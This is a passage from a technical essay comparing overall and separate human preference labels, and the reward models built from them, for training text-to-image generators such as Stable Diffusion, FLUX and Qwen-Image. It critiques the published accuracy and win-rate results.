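Kirstain and colleagues collected choices from real users partly for this reason. They argue that paid crowd workers lack the "original intent of the prompt's author". As evidence, they cite their experts, who predicted users' choices with 68.0% accuracy, only about a quarter of the way from chance (56.8%) to perfect prediction.

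The experts didn't know the users' intentions, but that can't explain all of their errors, because PickScore had no access to those intentions either and reached 70.5% accuracy. It had learned what Pick-a-Pic's users tend to like from hundreds of thousands of earlier choices, and the experts may have judged those tastes less well.

The argument is also about who should give the labels, not what they should record. A user who picks the more attractive teapot may know that the other one is closer to what they had in mind, but a single choice doesn't record this. Asking the same user separately which image came closer to their idea would measure faithfulness better than either an overall choice or an outsider's score.

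Separate ratings are slow to collect. RichHF-18K took around 3,000 hours of work for about 18,000 images, or ten minutes per image for the three annotators combined. By contrast, Pick-a-Pic's app recorded 968,965 rankings from 6,394 people while they were making pictures for themselves.

These choices were easy to collect, but the app had to generate a new image after almost every one. Kirstain and colleagues also required users to log in, limited how many choices each user could make, and banned those who judged unreasonably fast. Even a large number of choices between equally faithful images provides no information about faithfulness.

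### Who sets the weights?

Separate scores don't determine which image is better, because someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

Detailed instructions for an overall score don't necessarily specify how to weigh faithfulness against appearance. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) includes a five-point scale for overall quality. The top grade requires an image to look outstanding, match the prompt in all key aspects and have no noticeable artifacts. The next grade allows small faults in both appearance and content. Neither grade describes a stunning picture of a blue teapot made from a prompt for a red one, so annotators must decide for themselves how much the wrong color matters.

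The right weights may also differ from person to person. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimated individual weights from the ordinary choices of Pick-a-Pic users. The researchers had a vision-language model label 50,000 images for 512 visual attributes, in categories such as art style, colour palette, composition and mood. A few dozen choices per person are not enough to estimate 512 weights, so they reduced the attributes to 50 dimensions with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data. They then trained another model to score any image on each dimension.

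For user u, prompt c and image x, the personal reward is

r_u(c, x) = (G + b_u) · s(c, x)

where s(c, x) is the list of 50 scores, G contains the weights that all users share, and b_u contains the user's personal deviations from them. The team fitted both sets of weights with the Bradley–Terry model. A penalty on large deviations keeps users with few recorded choices close to the shared weights.

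The team tested the method on 631 users, with 50 unseen pairs for each. Personal weights predicted 77.1% of choices, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights. The improvement ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points, depending on how many earlier choices were available. Some of the choices that the experts failed to predict in Pick-a-Pic may therefore have reflected differences in taste rather than intentions missing from the prompt.

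Both accuracies may be somewhat too high. Pick-a-Pic's app keeps the winning image on screen for the next choice, so the same image could appear in a user's training and test pairs unless the team split the pairs by prompt. The 50 dimensions also describe visual attributes, so the result shows that people differ in the kinds of picture they like. It doesn't show whether they differ in how much faithfulness they would give up for appeal.

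Bai and colleagues simulated five users with known weights on five scores, including CLIP's score and an aesthetic score. From 100 choices per user, the method they tested learned weights that predicted about 90% of new choices, while the best single score predicted around 80%. A user's trade-off between faithfulness to the prompt and aesthetic appeal can thus be recovered from overall choices if each image has separate scores. Real users would be harder to model, because the simulated users always chose the image with the higher weighted total.

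Overall choices also contain weights, so the need for weights doesn't favor them over separate scores. In HPD v2, some of the weights came from the people who wrote the rule that puts looks first. Others came from the annotators, whose cultural preferences and biases inevitably affect their choices, as Abdel Magid and colleagues point out. Separate scores at least let developers change the weights later. With the same annotations, a shop that needs accurate product pictures could give faithfulness a high weight, and an artist looking for ideas could give it a low one.

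Researchers can also collect separate ratings and overall judgements together. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in MHP for aesthetics, detail quality, alignment and overall quality. The ImageReward and RichHF-18K teams also collected both kinds of label.

The order of the questions may affect the answers, though. MHP's guide defines the overall score as a combination of the other three scores and the annotator's own preferences, and ImageReward's system rejected rankings that contradicted earlier scores. Annotators may then base their overall answer on their earlier ones and choose differently than they would have without them. Asking for the overall choice first would avoid this, but annotators might then adjust the separate scores to justify that choice.

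An app like Pick-a-Pic could reduce the problem by asking for reasons only occasionally. After one in twenty choices, selected at random, it could ask which image was closer to what the user had in mind and which looked better. With 968,965 rankings, this would produce about 48,000 pairs of answers from people who knew what they had meant by the prompt.

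## Does training on separate signals give images that are both faithful and attractive?

Separate labels take longer to collect than overall choices, so they are worth the effort only if they lead to better images. Liang and colleagues tested this on Muse, using RAHF, their model for predicting RichHF-18K's annotations. Muse works differently from the Stable Diffusion models that generated most of the dataset's images, so the test also showed whether RAHF's scores carry over to another kind of generator.

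PaLM 2, a language model, wrote 12,564 prompts in the style of five handwritten ones. Muse made eight images for each prompt, and RAHF scored them for plausibility. The team added the highest-scoring image to the training set if its score was above a threshold. In the example they published, the threshold was 0.8, or 4.2 on the annotators' five-point scale. They then fine-tuned Muse on the selected images.

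Six people compared images from the tuned Muse and the original on 100 new prompts, without knowing which model had made which image. They judged the tuned version's image more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%, and saw no real difference in 31%.

These raters judged only plausibility, so the result doesn't measure faithfulness or attractiveness. A generator that hid hands to avoid malforming them would do well in this test, even if the prompt asked for someone waving. Adding ArtifactReward, which also targets artifacts, did little to improve faithfulness. The team also dropped every prompt for which all eight images fell below the threshold, so difficult subjects were probably rarer in the training set. They didn't tune another copy of Muse on images chosen by PickScore or at random, so the test can't show that separate labels work better than overall choices.

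Liang and colleagues used RAHF's aesthetic and overall scores, one at a time, to guide another generator, Latent Diffusion, towards a higher predicted score as it made an image. They show only example images for these two scores.

### Repairing only the faulty part

RAHF's heatmaps allow a more local correction. Liang and colleagues predicted a heatmap of an image's artifacts, then made a mask by keeping its strongest areas and enlarging them slightly. Muse inpainted the masked area to suit the prompt, producing several versions, and the team kept the one with the highest predicted plausibility.

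If the prompt asks for a red teapot and the picture shows a blue one with two spouts, the mask should cover the extra spout and leave the lighting and composition alone. The teapot will still be blue after the masked area is repainted. Repainting the regions that contradict the prompt might fix the colour, but RAHF is much worse at finding those regions than at finding flaws like the extra spout.

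The published examples include a baseball with the Parthenon on its cover and a 1960s camper van. Liang and colleagues give no figures for how often a repair succeeds or introduces a new fault. RAHF both locates the artifacts and picks the final version, so an artifact it can't detect is likely to remain.

### One score for the text and one for the image

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, start from a different complaint. They argue that CLIP, and the preference models built on it, underrate richly detailed images because a short prompt can't mention everything in them. They approximate CLIP's score for an image v and a text t as

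CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

where I(t) and I(v) are the amounts of information in the text and the image, and I(v; t) is the amount they share. Suppose that a prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image that shows all 4 and adds 4 of its own scores 4/√(4 × 8), or 0.71. A richer image that shows all 4 and adds 12 scores only 0.50. An image that shows just 3 of the 4 and adds 3 scores 0.61, so it beats the richer image despite being less faithful.

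The formula is only a rough analogy, since CLIP compares vectors and doesn't measure information, but it fits one of the team's results. When a language model expanded the prompts with details of style and content, the average CLIP score of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo fell from 0.340 to 0.326, while PickScore barely changed, falling by 0.02 points.

To correct the problem, Ba and colleagues had language models expand 360,000 short prompts from Pick-a-Pic, then used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to make one image from each expanded prompt. Each original prompt now had three images: the one a Pick-a-Pic user had rejected, the one they had chosen and the new one. The team assumed that the new image was the best of the three. Experts checked a sample of 1,000 and found that 95% of the new images met the requirements, but nobody compared the new images with the users' choices.

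The first of the team's two scores, ICT (Image-Contained-Text), is meant to measure how much of the prompt an image contains. The new image always has a training label of 1. The chosen image's label is its CLIP similarity divided by a threshold, up to a maximum of 1. The rejected image's label is calculated the same way but can't be higher than the chosen image's.

That last rule mixes overall preference back into the faithfulness score. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and a user chose a blue teapot with a CLIP similarity of 0.21 over a less attractive red one with 0.27. The blue teapot would get a label of 0.7 and the red one 0.9. Because the user chose the blue one, the rule lowers the red teapot's label to 0.7, even if the prompt asked for red.

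The second score, HP (High-Preference), uses the image alone. Training pushes the chosen image's score above the rejected one's, and the new image's above both, by a fixed margin. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined reward called ICT-HP.

Ba and colleagues report an improvement of about ten points in accuracy over PickScore, but it comes entirely from pairs that include the new images:

| Pair | PickScore | ICT-HP |
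|---|---|---|
| Chosen above rejected | 74.8% | 66.4% |
| New above chosen | 75.4% | 100% |
| New above rejected | 86.9% | 100% |
| Average | 79.0% | 88.8% |

ICT-HP is worse at predicting the only choices made by people. Its perfect results on the other pairs are also suspicious, because all the new images came from one modern generator, while Pick-a-Pic's came from older ones. A model could therefore get every pair right by recognising the generator's style.

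The team then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on each reward by following the reward's gradient through the last three steps of image generation. Ten annotators compared some of the results with the original generator's images on 300 prompts:

| Reward | GenEval | Aesthetic score | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 6.56 | – |
| PickScore | 0.66 | 6.92 | – |
| HPS v2 | 0.69 | 6.59 | – |
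| ImageReward | 0.70 | 6.57 | – |
| ICT | 0.71 | 6.56 | 56% |
| HP | – | 6.67 | 71% |
| ICT-HP | 0.70 | 6.56 | 67% |

Training on PickScore gave the highest aesthetic score but lower faithfulness on GenEval, the trade-off that critics of preference models expect. GenEval had risen when Wang and colleagues trained the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, though they used a different training method. Training on CLIP alone reduced the generator's GenEval score to 0.13. The team's formula doesn't explain this collapse, because it predicts sparse images that still show the right objects.

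ICT-HP avoided PickScore's loss of faithfulness, and people preferred its images about two to one. But its GenEval score rose only slightly, and its aesthetic score didn't change. Annotators judged both how well an image expressed the prompt and how attractive it was, but the study reports a single win rate, so we can't tell how much each quality contributed to the preference. HP, which ignores the prompt, beat the original generator slightly more often than ICT-HP did. But against the PickScore-trained generator, ICT-HP won 71% of the time and HP 62%. It therefore isn't clear how much the text score added.

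### A checklist in which missing objects cost more

A language model can also turn the prompt into a reward for faithfulness. *Arena-T2I Hard* describes a method in which Gemini 3 Pro splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions and records which depend on others. For example, a question about an object's colour depends on the object being present, and a question about the position of two objects depends on both being present. Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model, then answers the questions for each image. If the answer to one question is no, that question and every question that depends on it score 0. The reward is the share of questions that score 1.

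Suppose the prompt asks for a red teapot to the left of two white cups, and the generator draws a red teapot to the left of two white bowls. The model might correctly say that there are no cups, but still answer the later questions as if the bowls were cups:

| Question | Depends on | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a teapot? | – | yes | 1 |
| 2. Is the teapot red? | 1 | yes | 1 |
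| 3. Are there cups? | – | no | 0 |
| 4. Are there exactly two cups? | 3 | yes | 0 |
| 5. Are the cups white? | 3 | yes | 0 |
| 6. Is the teapot to the left of the cups? | 1 and 3 | yes | 0 |

A plain count of the answers would give this image 5/6, or 0.83, while the dependency rule gives it 2/6, or 0.33. An image with the right cups and a blue teapot would get 0.83 either way, because no other question depends on the teapot being red. The rule lowers the score more for a missing object than for a wrong colour, which seems reasonable, but the size of the reduction also depends on how many details the user gave about the object.

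The rule also spreads mistakes, because a wrong answer about an object affects every question that depends on it. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 questions. In one example, the prompt asked for the god Vishnu under a peepal tree. Gemini 3 Flash, which the team also tested, found the tree when asked each question separately but not when asked all 33 together. In the second case, the rule also cancelled the questions about the tree's leaves, its bark and the sunlight coming through it.

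### Adding two rewards fairly

*Arena-T2I Hard* uses the checklist as the reward for faithfulness and PickScore as the reward for aesthetic appeal. Simply adding the two rewards gives more influence to whichever varies more among the images for a prompt. The paper therefore calculates a separate GRPO advantage for each reward and adds the advantages, as Xue and colleagues did with HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Standardising each reward before adding them is called group reward-decoupled normalization, or GDPO.

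Here is an invented group of three images for the teapot prompt. The "plain sum" column adds the two rewards before standardising, and the last column standardises them first:

| Image | Checklist | PickScore | Plain sum | Checklist, standardised | PickScore, standardised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teapot, two white cups | 1.00 | 21.2 | −0.27 | +0.98 | −0.84 | +0.14 |
| Red teapot, two white bowls | 0.33 | 22.0 | +1.34 | −1.37 | +1.40 | +0.03 |
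| Blue teapot, two white cups | 0.83 | 21.3 | −1.07 | +0.39 | −0.56 | −0.17 |

With the plain sum, training would strongly encourage the bowls and discourage the only correct image. After standardising, the correct image has the highest total. If the checklist varies more than PickScore, standardising instead reduces the influence of faithfulness. Giving the signals equal influence is also a choice of weights.

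Both methods let a high score on one quality make up for a low score on the other. *PRISM* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) limits this with a penalty for the weakest quality. It scores an image from 0 to 1 for its match with the prompt (weight 0.5), aesthetics (0.25) and general preference (0.25). An image that scores 0.4, 1 and 1 has the same weighted average as one that scores 0.7 on everything, though someone who needs a red teapot would be more likely to choose the second. With the penalty, the second image still gets 0.7, but the first gets between 0.40 and 0.51, depending on how strong the penalty is.

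Tang and colleagues used this reward to train a model that rewrites prompts, and left the generator unchanged. The rewritten prompts raised the average CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.291 and the aesthetic score from 6.11 to 6.31, measured against the user's original prompt, but both scores are automatic.

### Comparison with single rewards

For the main experiment, the *Arena-T2I Hard* team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev on about 10,000 prompts from users of a public image leaderboard. They measured faithfulness on 310 much longer prompts, with about 30 questions each. People also compared images from the checklist-and-PickScore version of Stable Diffusion with those from the other versions. The last column shows how often they preferred the checklist-and-PickScore version:

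| Reward | Questions passed, Stable Diffusion | Questions passed, FLUX | People preferred checklist and PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 44.6% | 55.9% |
| PickScore | 35.3% | 46.3% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 28.1% | 46.8% | 63.0% |
| ImageReward | 33.1% | 42.5% | 95.5% |
| Four rewards added | 32.2% | 46.1% | 70.2% |
| Checklist and PickScore | 40.5% | 52.9% | – |

The combination gave the most faithful images from both generators. It also did best on DPG-Bench, an older test of faithfulness, where Stable Diffusion's score rose from 0.894 to 0.915 and FLUX's from 0.902 to 0.935. Adding four general-purpose rewards (PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward) gave no such improvement, so the gain didn't come simply from using more rewards. The best version of FLUX still failed almost half of the questions on the long prompts.

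Training on a single preference model had uneven effects. HPSv3 made Stable Diffusion less faithful and FLUX slightly more faithful. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, HPSv2.1 had the reverse effect, making a weak generator more faithful and a strong one less so. Preference training therefore doesn't always help weak generators and harm strong ones. Training on ImageReward damaged the look of Stable Diffusion's images more than their match with the prompt. The images were about as faithful as before, but people almost always rejected them, and the team suspects visible artifacts were the reason.

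On a separate set of ordinary prompts, training FLUX on the checklist alone raised its checklist score by 6.8% and lowered its PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both the checklist and PickScore raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Adding PickScore therefore seems to have improved faithfulness in this run, which fits PickScore's correlation with the RichHF-18K annotators' alignment scores. Alternatively, clearer images may have made the questions easier for the judging model to answer.

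The evidence that the images became more attractive is weaker. PickScore was one of the training rewards, so a higher PickScore doesn't show that the images looked better. The people in the study made 1,899 overall choices but didn't judge appearance separately. They also preferred these images to the PickScore-only version's by only a modest margin, 154 votes to 120.

The team reported separate win rates for faithfulness and aesthetics, based on comparisons by Gemini 3 Flash. Against the version trained on PickScore alone, the combined version of Stable Diffusion won 72.4% of the comparisons on faithfulness and 59.7% on aesthetics. But Gemini's instructions define the aesthetic score by which image is better "across most criteria", including faithfulness. The aesthetic win rate is within 0.2 points of the overall win rate for every trained opponent, so it probably measures overall preference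 rather than aesthetics alone. The faithfulness win rate comes from a keyword search of Gemini's written reasons, and the search couldn't classify 30–40% of them.

### Standardising made the images less faithful

The comparison with a plain sum is less favourable to *Arena-T2I Hard* than its abstract suggests. Gemini chose the standardised version of Stable Diffusion in 51.3% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, which is too close to a tie to mean much. On faithfulness, the plain sum won by 57.2% to 42.8%. This is probably because the checklist varied more than PickScore within each group, which gave faithfulness extra influence in the plain sum that standardising removed.

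Another version replaced PickScore with a second checklist about rendering, colour, lighting and composition. It lost the overall comparison by 48.3% to 51.7% but won on faithfulness by 60.3% to 39.7%. The team kept PickScore because it won overall and the second checklist took about ten times as much computation. A developer who cares most about faithfulness might reasonably choose the second checklist.

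The dependency rule had a clearer benefit. Without it, the generator won 45.8% of overall comparisons against the full method and was slightly less faithful to the prompt.

### Three rewards in a commercial generator

The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* describes separate rewards in a much larger system. The team fine-tuned vision-language models to give scores from 1 to 5 for three qualities:

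- The alignment reward measures how well an image matches the prompt and ignores how attractive it is. It checks objects and their number first, then attributes, positions and actions. An image that fails the first check can't get a high score.
- The aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting and texture. Its training data also include ratings for structural correctness and artifacts, so it mixes appeal with plausibility.
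- The portrait reward covers facial attractiveness, skin and hair, and also checks for faults such as the wrong number of fingers.

Each score is an average weighted by the model's probabilities. If the model gives 3 a probability of 10%, 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 30%, the score is 4.2.

The team standardises the rewards within each group of images, as in GDPO, and adds them with weights that depend on the kind of prompt. They give the portrait reward more weight for portraits and alignment more weight for lettering. The cap applies to the alignment score but not to the total, so an image with missing objects can still outscore the others if its aesthetic score is high enough.

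Other training choices limit reward hacking. The generator trains only on prompts whose images differ enough in reward, which leaves out groups where standardising the rewards would magnify trivial differences. It also trains only on selected steps of image generation, mainly the early ones that settle the layout. When the team trained on all 40 steps, the images deteriorated within a few iterations.

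The trained generator improved on every part of Qwen-Image-Bench, where a model trained on artists' labels scores images from 0 to 100:

| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 |
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 |

Alignment and aesthetics rose by almost the same amount, so faithfulness and appeal can improve together even in a strong generator. The generator's Elo rating on a public leaderboard rose from 1115 to 1193, which corresponds to winning about 61% of votes against the earlier version. But these figures are for the finished system, a new model that the team trained after reinforcement learning to imitate two specialised generators, one for making images and one for editing them. The results don't show how much each reward contributed, or whether a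 single overall reward would have done as well.

### Were separate human labels responsible?

None of these experiments shows that separate human labels caused the improvement. Liang and colleagues used separate labels but did not compare them with overall ones. The human labels in Ba and colleagues' training data were overall choices, and the rest came from CLIP and a fixed ranking.

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, AI models wrote the questions and answered them, and the only human labels behind the reward were the single choices that trained PickScore. Adding the checklist also added a judging model far larger than PickScore, so the gain over PickScore alone could come from the stronger judge. One comparison kept the judge the same but replaced the questions written for each prompt with 15 general ones, such as whether the key objects are present. The general questions lost on faithfulness, about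 38% to 62%, so specific questions help even with the same judge, but the comparison did not test human labels.

The Qwen team came closest to comparing the two kinds of label. They trained one reward model on people's choices between two images and another on people's scores for single images, using the same type of vision-language model and images from the same pool of generators. They then trained a generator with each reward model. In the published examples, the generator trained with the score-based reward model produced finer textures and fewer artifacts.

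The team attributes this to the scores, which record how good an image is rather than only which of two is better. But the instructions also differed. Annotators comparing images had to prioritize the match with the prompt, then structural faults, then texture, and finally aesthetic appeal, which is nearly the reverse of HPD v2's rule. Those scoring single images rated only quality and fidelity. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* gives no measurements for this comparison, and its examples concern the images' appearance, not their faithfulness.

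RichHF-18K would allow a cleaner test, because the same annotators gave each image both separate scores and an overall score. Researchers could train one reward model on the overall score and another of the same design on the separate scores, then use each to train a copy of the same generator for the same number of steps. One group of raters would judge which images matched the prompt better, and another would judge which were more appealing without seeing the prompt. About 800 independent comparisons for each quality would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55-to-45 preference.
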